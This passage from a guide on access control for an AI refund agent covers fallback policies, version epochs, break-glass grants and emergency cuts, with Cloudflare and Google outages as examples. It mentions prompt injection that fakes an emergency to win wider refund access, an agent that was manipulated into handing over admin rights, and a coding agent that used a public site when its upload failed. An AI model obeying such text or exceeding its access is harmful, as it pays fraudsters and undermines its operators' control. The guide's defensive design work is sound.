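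Requests to Google Cloud pass through Service Control, which checks whether each one is authorised and within its quota. On May 29, Google added a new kind of quota check and released the code region by region. The new code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet, so the release reached every region without running the faulty lines.

Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone inserted a policy change with blank fields. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the change to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same data and crashed again, in all regions at once.

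Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The code had an off switch, which was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and had reached every region after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's status page was also down, so its first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

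The retailer could repeat this on a small scale by upgrading its gateway software one machine at a time and then sending a new policy file to all of them at once. The June outage also shows that a staged release tests only what runs. If no customer in the 5 percent group loses a parcel, the lost-parcel rule is still untested after ten days without problems.

Google has since promised to copy such data in stages, with time to detect problems, even where the business wants it everywhere at once. Working in stages is harder when a restriction is urgent. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability and broke 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Urgency justifies shortening the stages but not skipping them. The retailer can load an emergency ban on one gateway, run its fixed test cases through that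 gateway, and load the ban on the others a minute later.

Both of these failures were crashes, which monitoring software detects almost immediately. A policy that allows refunds to the wrong people produces no errors. Every refund goes through, response times look normal, and the customers who receive the money have no reason to complain.

### Deciding in advance when to go back

A fallback version is the policy named in advance to take over when the current one fails or ends. Besides naming one, the retailer has to decide which signals should prompt a return to it and who may act on them.

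| Signal | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The policy engine reports errors in a rule | Someone renamed or removed a field | Return automatically |
| More than 20 lost-parcel refunds of $500 or more in a day | Wrong tracking data, or a fraud | Return automatically |
| No refusals for a whole day | The engine may have stopped enforcing | The operator on duty checks at once |
| More complaints about refused refunds | The policy may be too strict | The head of refunds decides |

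The limit of 20 comes from the replay. If lost-parcel refunds arrived independently at an average of 7.5 a day, chance alone would produce a day with 20 or more about once in 25 years. Real claims cluster, for instance after a storm or in December, so false alarms will be more common. The replay probably also undercounted these claims, and the retailer should reset the limit once it has figures from the 50 percent stage.

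Goujon supports two of the other signals. The model's target is for under 0.1 percent of policy evaluations to fail, not counting proper refusals, which is less than one failure a day for the retailer. If failures use up that allowance too quickly, the organisation freezes further changes. Goujon also treats a policy engine that never refuses anything as a warning sign, because a day without refusals could mean that the agent stayed within its limits or that somebody switched the engine to log-only mode.

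Automatic return is reasonable here because the fallback allows nothing that version 8 refuses. Version 8's draft defines that fallback as version 7's rules plus the gift-card ban. A false alarm sends a handful of customers a day to a supervisor. Goujon's rule lets one authorised person tighten a policy, so the operator on duty can order the return at 3 a.m. without finding a second signatory.

With plain version 7 as the fallback, a fraudster who guessed how the system worked could file a burst of lost-parcel claims, exceed the limit and make gift-card refunds available again.

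### Why "restore the previous version" is ambiguous

Suppose version 8 has been fully in force for six weeks when the courier changes the format of its tracking feed. The retailer's lookup can't read the new codes and reports every parcel as lost. Nobody has changed the policy, but the limit is now effectively $800 for every refund to a card, whether the item was lost, scratched or unwanted.

The operator on duty sees the alarm, finds an instruction to "restore the previous version", and replaces version 8 with version 7. This stops the current loss but allows an older one to resume, because it brings back the $500 limit and removes the gift-card ban, which the head of refunds imposed after version 7 was written.

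| Request | Version 8 with the broken feed | Version 7 | Version 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 to a card for a scratched phone | Allow, wrongly | Refuse | Refuse |
| $300 to a gift card | Refuse | Allow, wrongly | Refuse |
| $650 to a card for a parcel that really is lost | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

The right fallback is a new version 9 that combines version 7's rules with the ban. Its text is the same as version 8's without the lost-parcel permission. Deleting a permission can only tighten a Cedar policy, so nobody has to analyse the change under pressure. The drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that customers with real losses have to wait for a supervisor until the retailer repairs the lookup.

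Version 9 also helps in this incident because it never reads the carrier's status. A fallback that depends on fewer outside facts than the version it replaces will keep working through more kinds of failure, though not all of them. Version 9 still reads the refund's destination, so if the payments team renamed that field, both versions would refuse every refund.

The retailer should test the fallback before it releases version 8. Eight of the nine sample requests in the draft get the same answer under versions 8 and 9. The ninth, a $799 refund for a lost parcel, changes from "allow" to "refuse". If the test program reused version 8's answers without correcting this one, it would block the fallback during the incident that required it.

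### Giving the old rules a new number

It may seem pedantic to call the restored policy version 9 when most of its text is version 7's. Goujon bases the whole return procedure on this number. Each policy carries a number that only ever rises, called an epoch, and so does every credential issued under that policy. The enforcement points also keep a minimum, and reject anything numbered below it. For the retailer, a return takes three steps:

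1. Publish version 7's rules and the gift-card ban as version 9.
2. Revoke the credentials issued under version 8.
3. Raise the minimum to 9, so that no enforcement point accepts version 8 or anything issued under it.

If the operator instead brought back version 7 under its old number, every enforcement point would reject it, because 7 is below the minimum. The operator could lower the minimum to 7, but enforcement points would then accept version 8 again too. Using a new number lets the operator restore old rules without readmitting any version the retailer has withdrawn.

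Revoking credentials matters because some carry their own limits. Suppose the retailer released version 8 and gave the agent a payment-service token with an $800 ceiling to replace one with a $500 ceiling. Loading version 9 at the gateway doesn't change that token. If the agent bypasses the gateway, the payment service will still pay up to $800. Revocation also takes time to reach every service.

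A version number also protects against old files with valid signatures. Two people signed version 7, and their signatures will verify for as long as the keys remain valid. Someone who wanted gift-card refunds back could load the old file without forging anything, and a colleague could load it by accident when restoring a gateway from last month's backup. The signatures show that the retailer once approved the text, but a gateway can detect that the approval is out of date only from the version number. If a platform has no built-in minimum version number, the pipeline that loads policies can refuse any file whose number isn't higher than the last one loaded.

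Software updates have the same problem, because an attacker who takes over an update server can send computers an old signed file and bring back a version with a known flaw. The Update Framework, which Samuel and colleagues described in 2010, protects against this by having each computer remember the highest version number it has seen and reject any file with a lower one.

But an attacker can also keep serving the current file forever, so the computer never receives a newer one. Version numbers don't help, because the computer has never received a higher number. The framework therefore puts an expiry date on its signed files, and a computer that receives only an expired file can detect that something is wrong.

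At the retailer, a network fault could freeze the policy in the same way. A gateway that lost contact with the policy store just before the return would keep using version 8 because it would not have received version 9. If each policy file came with a signed statement that it was still current, the gateway could handle up to 600 more requests under version 8 with a statement valid for 24 hours, or about 25 with one valid for an hour. Goujon similarly has an enforcement point refuse calls once its list of revoked items is older than a fixed limit.

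A gateway that rejects its policy may have to stop the agent, whereas a computer that rejects a software update keeps running its existing software. If the signed statements confirming that a policy is current expire very quickly, a brief fault in the signing service can therefore cause an outage. These statements are separate from version 8's end date of January 31, 2027, because a program can confirm every hour that version 8 is still current, but a person has to decide whether the retailer still needs it.

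### Restoring a known good file

Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025 shows what returning to an earlier file involves in practice. As in the courier example, the program that failed had not changed. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change to a database's access permissions. A query on that database produced a file for the system that tells bots from human visitors. After the change, the query returned duplicate rows, and the file grew past the software's limit of 200 entries. Programs that route web traffic crashed when they read the file.

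Cloudflare's staff had trouble identifying the file as the cause. A scheduled query rebuilt it every five minutes, and only part of the database had the new permissions, so some runs produced a good file and others a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again. The company's status page, hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time, and staff suspected an attack.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
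|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors |
| 13:05 | Staff route two affected services around the failing software |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the file is the trigger and work on restoring an old one |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation of new files and finish testing the old one |
| 14:30 | The good file is in place worldwide, and most services recover |
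| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

The company's systems can send a file around the world in seconds, but nearly an hour passed between the decision to restore an old file and its arrival everywhere. Staff had to stop the scheduled job, put the good file into the distribution queue by hand and force the traffic software to restart. If they had left the job running, its next run could have replaced the restored file within five minutes.

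The retailer may have such a job too. If its pipeline loads the newest approved policy from the repository every few minutes and an operator pastes version 9 directly into the gateway, the pipeline will soon replace it with version 8. The operator has to publish version 9 through the pipeline or pause the pipeline first. The instructions for returning to an earlier version should specify which method to use, and someone should have tested them.

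As service came back, a backlog of people trying to log in overwhelmed Cloudflare's dashboard and made it unreliable for most of another hour. The retailer would have a similar problem if the agent retried a whole afternoon of failed refunds at once, so it should retry them gradually.

Google and Cloudflare recovered differently. Google switched off the code that read the bad data, so its engineers didn't need to know which earlier data was sound. That was quicker, but it worked only because someone had already built the switch and Google could do without the new check for a while. The retailer can't switch off its refund limit in the same way, but it could switch off the lost-parcel permission, as version 9 does.

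### What a return can't undo

Version 9 stops further wrong refunds but does not recover the money already paid. Goujon's procedure for stolen signing keys reruns the checks on every action taken during the suspect period, and the retailer can do the same to find the wrong payments. It would rerun version 8 on all refunds since the feed changed, using the correct parcel statuses. A person would then review any refund that version 8 now refuses.

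Version 9 would be the wrong choice for this check because it also refuses $650 for a parcel that really was lost. Even the correct list will include some customers who deserved their money. For example, a supervisor might well have approved $700 for a badly damaged phone.

Goujon wants the plan for each sensitive action to include a way to reverse it, and sets a target of undoing any autonomous action in under five minutes. Irreversible actions need a person's approval beforehand. A retailer can cancel a replacement parcel within five minutes if it hasn't left the warehouse. A refund that has reached a customer's bank account can hardly be reversed that quickly, which is a reason to keep the limit on automatic refunds low.

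A fallback also goes out of date as the agent's tools change. Suppose the retailer replaces the tool `issue_refund` with `send_refund` and updates version 8 to match. If nobody updates version 9, it has no rule for the new tool, and returning to it would stop every refund. A broad permission in the old rules causes a less obvious failure, because it may also cover tools that the retailer has added since. The retailer should rerun the fallback's tests whenever a tool changes.

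The retailer may also need to restore the agent's earlier instructions. When it released version 8, it told the agent that it could refund lost parcels under $800. If those instructions remain in place under version 9, the agent will keep promising refunds that the gateway refuses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend versioning and rollback to return a system to "known-good agent behaviours", but an agent's behaviour depends on more than its policy file. The retailer can record the policy, instructions, tool definitions and model together as one release. It may still be unable to restore the model if the supplier has withdrawn it.

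### When no valid policy can be loaded

The gateway may be unable to load a valid policy because the new file is damaged, the signature fails, or the policy store is out of reach. It can then refuse all requests (fail closed), keep using the last good policy (which Cloudflare calls "fail stale"), or allow all requests (fail open).

| Response | The case for it | What it would mean for refunds |
|---|---|---|
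| Refuse everything | No money leaves without a rule that allows it | About 25 customers an hour wait for a person |
| Keep the last good policy | Customers notice nothing, and people have approved the rules | Any fault in that policy continues, and newer restrictions don't arrive |
| Allow everything | The service matters more than the check | No refund limit, and the agent can change payout accounts |

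Google and Cloudflare both have reasons to fail open. In its report on the June outage, Google promised to isolate the functions of Service Control so that requests could still go through when one check failed. If a quota check is missing for an hour, some customers use more computing power than they paid for, which costs far less than a worldwide outage. Google doesn't specify whether the promise covers authorisation checks. Failing open there would be much worse, since strangers could reach customers' data.

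Cloudflare now tries the last good configuration first. If there isn't one, it chooses between reduced protection and no service, depending on which would do less harm in that product. For bot detection, it chose to let traffic through. Cloudflare believes a repeat of the November fault would now stop at an early stage and affect only a small percentage of traffic. The mechanism is plausible, but this is the company's assessment of its own repair.

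There is almost no good reason for an agent that pays out money to fail open. When the policy engine is unavailable, Goujon would refuse any action with a financial effect, because nobody could reliably revoke the agent's right to act during the failure. Under this approach, the agent could continue only with lower-risk actions it already had permission for. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want agents to stop and escalate to a person in uncertain situations, but they also recommend designs that keep part of the service running when some functions fail.

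The retailer could manage if its gateways refused every request, since 25 requests an hour at two minutes each take 50 minutes, which one supervisor could just about handle. A larger company with 25,000 requests an hour could not do this, and its managers would feel strong pressure to switch the checks off. A sensible compromise is for each gateway to keep a local copy of version 9, use it until the signed statement confirming that it is current expires, and then refuse requests. If the statement lasts one hour, the retailer would issue about 25 refunds, each below $500, under rules that might be slightly out of date.

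The retailer should choose which policy counts as "last good". During the courier failure, version 8 loaded without an error and would pass any automatic check of its format and signature, but it was causing the damage. A gateway that kept the last file it had loaded would keep version 8.

Missing data needs the same decision as a missing policy. In the November outage, Cloudflare's older traffic software kept running with the oversized file but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers with rules that blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. The retailer's lookup made the opposite error when it treated an unreadable status as "lost". If it had returned no status, version 8 would have refused the higher refunds, and nobody would have needed version 9.

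## Widening an agent's access in an emergency

On the Friday after Thanksgiving, a fault at the retailer's payment provider charges some customers twice for televisions and laptops. They want the second charge refunded immediately because it has emptied some of their bank accounts. Version 8 blocks most refunds of $500 or more, and a proper change to the limit would take two signatures and days of testing. The managers want the agent to be able to issue refunds of up to $2,000 for the next four hours.

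An emergency grant is a temporary widening of access outside the normal approval process. Engineers often call this break-glass access, after the fire alarm behind a pane of glass. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing further outages, uses the term for procedures that let certain people raise their own privileges to deal with a severe incident.

### Why have an emergency route

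Nobody can foresee every emergency when writing a policy. Preuveneers and Joosen make this argument about medical records in *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass*, where fixed rules can keep a doctor from information needed urgently to treat a patient. People tend to work around rules that have no emergency exception. At the retailer, someone could pay the refunds from a shared administrator account, which hides who made each payment, or raise the permanent limit to $2,000 and forget to lower it.

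The evidence for both shortcuts comes from studies of people, not agents. In the hospital interviews for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most staff denied sharing login details and the researchers never saw it happen, but five members of the support team said it did. Interviewees attributed it to a lack of time or of a free computer, and a physician imagined a busy colleague saying on the phone, "Just fix it, I'm busy". These interviews suggest why people share accounts but don't measure how often they do it.

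The evidence about loosened rules is better. Xu and colleagues studied what administrators do when a system refuses someone who should have access (*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, 2017). Many of the security mistakes they found came from administrators using trial and error to work around the refusal. According to Shen, Shan and Zhou in *Multiview*, 38.1 percent of the study's cases introduced a security misconfiguration. They also describe a forum question about the Apache web server, where the most popular answer was to switch off access control altogether.

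In another of their examples, a volunteer, Alice, needs to read one year's applications. The administrator can write a rule for that year's folder, but it is easier to give her access to every year's folder or add her to the staff group. All three options give Alice the access she needs, but only the first limits her to that year's applications.

Xu and colleagues blame uninformative error messages for much of the guesswork, and two later experiments support them. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, 32 administrators worked on six real cases, and better log messages cut the number of insecure fixes from 27 to one. In *Multiview*, 20 professionals and graduate students worked on five cases, sometimes with a tool that listed several possible fixes, kept each as narrow as it could, and showed what else each would change. With it, the share of insecure fixes fell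 from 44.0 percent to 2.0 percent. The same team built and tested both tools, and the participants weren't under pressure from waiting customers.

The retailer can still use the idea. If the operator on duty sees "no permission covers this amount", the obvious fix is to add a narrow permission, whereas an operator who sees only "access denied" may start switching things off.

Emergency access is itself a risk, especially if it exists all the time. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues against keeping powerful accounts ready for emergencies, citing a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker used such an account. It proposes instead an emergency account that can only request temporary access, which several people must approve.

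### The terms of a grant

The retailer can settle most of the terms before anything goes wrong.

| Part of the grant | For the payment failure |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The payment provider confirms double charges, and more than 30 customers are waiting |
| Requester | The operator on duty, by name |
| Approver | The risk manager or a named deputy, never the requester |
| Scope | The refund agent; confirmed second charges only; back to the card that was charged |
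| Time limit | 4 hours |
| Cap | 20 refunds of up to $2,000 each, so $40,000 in all |
| Alert | An immediate message to the head of refunds and the security team |
| Log | Every call the agent makes under the grant, marked with the grant's number |
| End | Automatic, when either the time or the cap runs out |
| Review | Within two working days, by someone who neither requested nor approved the grant |

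The trigger needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent or its customers, since anyone can write to a refund agent and claim to have paid twice. Here the evidence is the provider's own record of double charges. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* similarly describes an emergency override for health records that requires verified evidence of the emergency and opens only the smallest set of records relevant to the patient's condition.

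AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* suggests precise triggers, such as "agent error rate exceeds 50% for 15 minutes", so that operators don't lose time debating whether the situation is serious enough.

An emergency grant is a loosening change, so under Goujon's scheme it needs two signatures beforehand. The retailer can meet this requirement by having both signatories approve the table above as a template, weeks before the holidays. On the day, the approver only has to confirm that the trigger has occurred and that the request fits the template. If the emergency doesn't fit any template, the approver has to judge the scope under pressure, which is a reason to keep such grants very small.

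### Why a time limit doesn't bound an agent

Prefactor's *Break-Glass Access (Agent)*, a vendor's glossary entry reviewed in April 2026, defines the agent version as elevated permissions in response to a critical incident. It requires logging, an automatic time limit and a later review. It has no limit on how many actions the agent takes or what they are worth. The most the retailer could pay out under such a grant is

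```
worst case = largest refund × refunds per hour × hours
```

The managers know the first and third numbers. They tend to assume the second.

| Pace of the agent | Refunds in 4 hours | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 25 an hour, as usual | 100 | $200,000 |
| 600 an hour | 2,400 | $4.8 million |
| Either pace, with a cap of 20 refunds | 20 | $40,000 |

At 600 refunds an hour, the agent would issue one every six seconds. It could reach that rate if several copies worked through a backlog, a fault made it repeat calls, or many people heard that it was paying large claims.

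The habit of relying on time limits probably comes from managing people's access. A clerk who needs two minutes for each refund can make at most 120 in four hours, so if each refund is capped at $2,000, the worst case is $240,000. An agent has no comparable natural pace, so a time limit alone does not limit how much it can do. An emergency grant also needs a cap on the number and value of the agent's actions.

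*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a measure called "authority-time", which adds up how much elevated authority an agent holds during a task and for how long. It would show the retailer which grants stay open longer than needed. But it has a similar gap, because four hours at a $2,000 limit gives the same authority-time whether the agent makes 100 refunds or 2,400.

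The cap can run out before the emergency ends. If every request needed the grant, 20 refunds would last 48 minutes at the usual pace and two minutes at 600 an hour. The approver can then read the 20 refunds and open a second grant if they look right. If the provider can supply a list of affected orders, it is better to limit the grant to those orders and pay each once. The retailer then doesn't have to guess the cap, because the list shows 63 orders and $58,000 in second charges.

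The $40,000 covers only refunds that need the grant. If the agent issued 600 refunds an hour, version 8's ordinary permission would let it pay almost $1.2 million in refunds under $500 over four hours, so the everyday policy would benefit from an hourly cap.

With a cap of 20 refunds, the managers should ask whether the agent needs wider access, since a supervisor could make 20 refunds by hand in 40 minutes. In AWS's runbooks, people likewise do the agent's work by following a written procedure until the agent can resume. A grant makes sense for the retailer when hundreds of customers are waiting and every supervisor is busy.

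### Adding the grant to version 8

The grant is safest when written as a separate permission alongside version 8, leaving the text that the two people signed unchanged.

```
// Emergency grant 1: remove after the incident
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount <= 2000 &&
  context.amount <= context.second_charge_due &&
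  context.now < datetime("2026-11-27T23:00:00Z") &&
  context.grant_refunds_used < 20
};
```

The gateway supplies all the facts except the amount. `second_charge_due` is what the retailer still owes the customer for the double charge. It is zero for customers who weren't charged twice and falls to zero once the agent has paid. If any of these fields is missing, Cedar skips the permission, so the agent can't use the grant. Version 8's bans still override every permission, so the grant doesn't reopen refunds to gift cards or changes to payout accounts.

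The cap guards against errors in `second_charge_due`. If the provider's data goes wrong the way the courier's tracking feed did, every order could suddenly seem to have a second charge.

An agent that makes calls in parallel can exceed the limit of 20 refunds. If two calls arrive together after 19 refunds, the gateway can read the count as 19 for both and let both through. To prevent this, the gateway should reserve one of the 20 places before it allows a call, and return the place only if the payment service confirms that no money moved. It should also count only refunds that needed the grant, so that a $60 refund under the ordinary rule doesn't use up a place. It can identify these refunds from Cedar's list of the rules behind each decision.

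Another approach is to build the limit on uses into the credential. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a paper on checking an agent's authority at the moment it acts, cites earlier work on "consumable credentials", which stop working after a set number of uses. If the retailer's payment service offers such tokens, the retailer could give the agent one that works for 20 refunds.

The gateway also has to check at every call whether the grant has expired. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested agents in situations where the policy had changed. Agents that acted on a stored copy of the policy violated the current one in 120 of 240 trials, compared with 1 of 240 when they reread the policy first.

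Also checking the policy's version number removed that last violation, but agents then completed only 83 of the 120 actions the policy allowed, compared with all 120 when they only reread the policy. For the retailer, reading the current policy at each call is probably enough, because the cap limits the loss from a rare violation.

AgentCore's rules can't compare dates, so the rule above won't work there as written. A scheduled job has to remove the permission, and if the job fails, the permission stays in place. The retailer could instead build a separate emergency tool that itself checks the time, the second charge and the count, and permit the agent to use it. That tool must pay only to the card that was charged, because version 8's gift-card ban names `issue_refund` and wouldn't apply to a tool with another name.

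AgentCore also offers a much cruder override. An operator can put the whole policy engine into `LOG_ONLY` mode with one command, and AWS points out that no policy can deny anything in this mode. The double-charged customers would get their money, but so would the gift-card fraudsters, and the override would not end automatically after four hours.

Putting a single rule into `LOG_ONLY` would not let a $1,300 refund through. Version 8's limit is part of a permission, so taking that permission out of force would stop routine refunds. Taking the gift-card ban out of force would bring back the fraud. The retailer should allow only a few people to change the engine's mode, and it should send an alert whenever someone does.

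### When no approver answers

If neither the risk manager nor the deputy can be reached, the unanswered request should count as a refusal. The agent doesn't get the wider access, version 8 stays in force, and supervisors pay the most urgent refunds by hand. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* cites a decision in Microsoft's agent governance toolkit, accepted on September 13, 2026, to use an "action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol". Going by its name, each approval applies to a particular action, which can't proceed without it.

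This default would be wrong in some hospitals. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, argues that clinicians must be able to bypass access control in a crisis, because access to information then matters more than privacy. A doctor can't wait for a deputy to answer the phone before checking an unconscious patient's record for allergies. A customer who is owed $1,300 may suffer hardship over a weekend, but the retailer can pay late and cover any bank charges.

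The retailer can reduce the harm with a second, smaller template that the operator on duty may open alone. It might allow five refunds of up to $1,000 each within an hour, limiting the total to $5,000. The alert would go out at once, and someone would review the grant the next morning. The two signatories would have approved the template and its use by one person in advance.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for controlling agents' changes to computer systems, gives the emergency power to people instead. The broker normally refuses to act when something fails, such as when it can't reach the service that lists revoked permissions. A certified operator can then sign an override, which the broker carries out only if a separate emergency policy allows that change. Each override raises an alert and goes into a permanent record. The paper's security proof doesn't cover overrides,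 so their safety depends on the operators and the emergency policy.

### Whether an agent may ask for its own grant

The agent is often the first to encounter a rule that blocks legitimate work. If it can't ask for more access, it may leave the customer without help or try something worse, like the coding agent that turned to a public site when its upload failed. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) cites the `sudo` command on Unix computers, which lets an ordinary user run one task with higher privileges without keeping them, and argues that agents need a comparable permission model.

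*Sovereign Execution Broker* is stricter and keeps emergency credentials away from agents altogether. This is sensible because an attacker who can put text in front of an agent will naturally describe an emergency, claiming that the payment system is down, management has approved larger refunds and customers are desperate. An agent that can grant itself emergency access could then issue the fraudulent refunds.

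Requiring a person's approval removes part of this danger. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested an approval gate in simulation and found that it blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. Without the gate, they all went ahead. But the approvals were random, so the test shows only that the gate worked as programmed. It did not address the harder problem of whether people approve the right requests.

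*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that someone who sees only "allow this action?" can't tell what authority they are granting, or to whom. The paper reserves such prompts for consequential actions, but treats the right number of them as an open research problem. Fewer prompts tire people less, but the important prompt may then come only after an irreversible step.

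*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends that the explanation shown to the approver come from facts held by the system that issues the permission, such as the task and the access requested. The agent's own account is unsafe because a hidden instruction may control it. The paper also proposes experiments comparing batches of explained requests with individual prompts, measuring how many malicious requests people approve and how long people take to decide. Until someone runs them, the idea is plausible but untested.

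On balance, the retailer should let the agent ask for a grant but not open, approve or extend one. A request about one customer should lead at most to approval of that one refund. If the agent sends 30 requests about double charges within ten minutes, the monitoring software can page the operator, who checks with the payment provider and decides whether to request the grant. The operator must base that decision on the provider's record, because fraudsters could also produce 30 requests.

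Monitoring software shouldn't open an access grant by itself either. If it did so on a false alarm, the agent would pay out money, which wouldn't happen with an automatic return to a stricter policy.

### When the exception becomes routine

An emergency route that works well is convenient, so people start to use it for ordinary work. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a hospital's electronic patient records. The system let staff exceed their normal access through an exception mechanism that left a record for auditors. The study found exceptions "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions".

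This also made the audit impossible. The hospital had relied on later review to make up for easy access, but the log was too large, and the reasons staff gave were too uninformative, for anyone to search it for misuse. The study is old and concerns clinicians, who had patients to treat and good reasons to open records. An agent could make the problem worse, because it can use an exception hundreds of times a day and supply a fluent reason each time.

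The retailer can keep its reviews manageable by keeping grants rare. The reviewer of the Thanksgiving grant would check that the provider confirmed the fault, match every refund to a second charge, and compare what the grant allowed with what the agent used. If the agent made 14 refunds and the largest was $1,340, the next template could have a limit of $1,500.

An emergency grant that the retailer opens every few weeks has become part of the agent's regular work. The 2009 thesis reached a similar conclusion about hospitals and recommended fitting access control to the way care is actually given. If double charges keep occurring, the managers should draft a permanent rule for them, with two signatures and the usual tests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that such additions also need review over time, because each can be reasonable while together they give an agent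 far too much access.

### Rehearsing before it matters

Cloudflare's outage of December 5, 2025 began with a killswitch, an emergency control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule, which its staff had used successfully before (Cloudflare, 2025). The company was protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Its firewall needed to inspect larger requests, so engineers began raising the limit in stages from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, and the engineers didn't need it that day, so they turned it off with the killswitch.

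They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used the killswitch on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. The testing tool depended on a rule of this kind. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for the results the rule would have produced and failed with an error because there were none.

The killswitch bypassed the staged release and reached every server within seconds. Errors began at 08:47 UTC, and the change had fully spread by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Staff reversed the change at 09:11, and service returned a minute later. The faulty code had been in the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software for many years. The newer version, written in another programming language, handled the same change without error.

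Killswitches, which remove rules, and emergency grants, which add them, both depend on code that rarely runs. Experience and a written procedure didn't help the engineers with a case they had never tried. This is a reason to try each control on every kind of rule it might have to act on, rather than to do without it. The reliability blog Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly favours killswitches, arguing that systems always end up behaving in unexpected ways and that operators need to be able to change them while they run.

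Access itself can fail in an emergency. According to *Code Orange*, Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from tools they needed in both of its late-2025 outages. In the November outage, customers who weren't already signed in to the company's dashboard also couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's own check that a visitor is human, and Turnstile was down.

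Cloudflare reports in its May 2026 follow-up that only a handful of people had been able to use its emergency access, and with few tools. It has since built backup ways of authorising staff for 18 important services, and it held a drill with more than 200 people on April 7, 2026. It gives no figures on how much faster staff can now respond.

AWS recommends talking through emergency procedures every quarter and carrying them out in a test environment twice a year. It also advises keeping the instructions somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent's systems, with offline copies for whoever is on call. The retailer could run this drill in October, in the test system it uses for simulated runs:

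| What the drill tries | Required result |
|---|---|
| A 21st refund under the grant | Refuse |
| Two refunds at the same moment with one place left | Allow one, refuse the other |
| A refund that the agent proposes before the end time and sends after it | Refuse |
| A second refund of the same double charge | Refuse |
| A $900 refund to a gift card | Refuse |
| A change to a payout account | Refuse |
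| A request when neither approver answers | The grant stays closed, and supervisors receive the cases |
| Failure of the job that removes the permission | The cap still holds, and the operator gets an alert |

The retailer should also time the drill, from the first double charge to the first refund under the grant. If that takes 50 minutes, a supervisor working by hand would have refunded about 25 customers before the agent refunded its first.

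## Cutting an agent's access in an emergency

On a Saturday afternoon in January, the refund agent starts issuing ten refunds a minute instead of its usual one every two or three minutes. Each is under $500, so version 8 allows it, but many are for parcels that the carrier delivered weeks ago. The operator on duty can't yet tell whether the cause is fraud, a faulty tool or a rush of genuine returns after the holidays. The operator needs an emergency restriction, which cuts an agent's access immediately, before the normal review.

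### Five cuts, from mildest to strongest

| Cut | When it fits | Who may order it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval for each refund | The pattern is odd but may be innocent | The operator on duty, or monitoring software |
| Remove the refund tool | The refunds are clearly wrong, and the agent's other work looks sound | The operator, or monitoring software if the managers agreed to it in advance |
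| Make the agent read-only | The agent misuses several tools, or nobody knows which | The operator |
| Revoke its credentials | Someone may have stolen them, or calls are bypassing the gateway | The operator or the security team |
| Stop the agent | It is leaking what it reads, or a milder cut has failed | The operator or the security team |

All five tighten access, so under Goujon's scheme one authorised person can impose any of them and have it reviewed later. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, also says that the people who review an agent's actions should be able to stop it, remove its tools or force a switch to manual working. Otherwise they can approve actions but can't really intervene.

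An order to cut an agent's access should go to the gateway or the payment service, never through the agent's own chat. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

If supervisors approve each refund, honest customers can still get their money back, but only at a modest rate. At ten refunds a minute and two minutes per decision, the retailer would need 20 supervisors. With fewer, a queue builds up, which is acceptable for an hour as long as supervisors don't rush their decisions to clear it. Cedar can't pause a call until a person approves it, so the retailer has to build this mode beforehand, for instance by forbidding `issue_refund` and letting the agent send proposed refunds to the supervisors.

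Relying on the pause button in the agent's own software is riskier. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents and found that in every one, some actions could still take effect after a pause, a cancellation or a timeout. In realistic customer-service tests, the models made their changes one at a time, so they didn't trigger the flaw in the approval pauses. Khan recommends a check outside the framework and distributes one, but the framework tests don't depend on it.

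A read-only restriction is short in Cedar:

```
// Emergency restriction: look things up, change nothing
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action,
  resource
) unless {
  action in [Action::"look_up_order", Action::"look_up_parcel"]
};
```

This rule lists the tools the agent may still use, so it also blocks any tool the retailer adds later. It doesn't use any field that could be missing, so a missing field can't cause Cedar to skip it. But a read-only agent that still answers customers can give one customer another's address. To stop that kind of leak, the operator has to stop the agent's replies too.

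On AgentCore, the retailer could have both signatories approve such a ban in advance, load it in `LOG_ONLY`, and later switch it to `ACTIVE` with one command. While the ban is in `LOG_ONLY`, the number of decisions it would have flipped should match the number of changes the agent makes, so the retailer can check daily that the ban would work.

### How long a cut takes to bite

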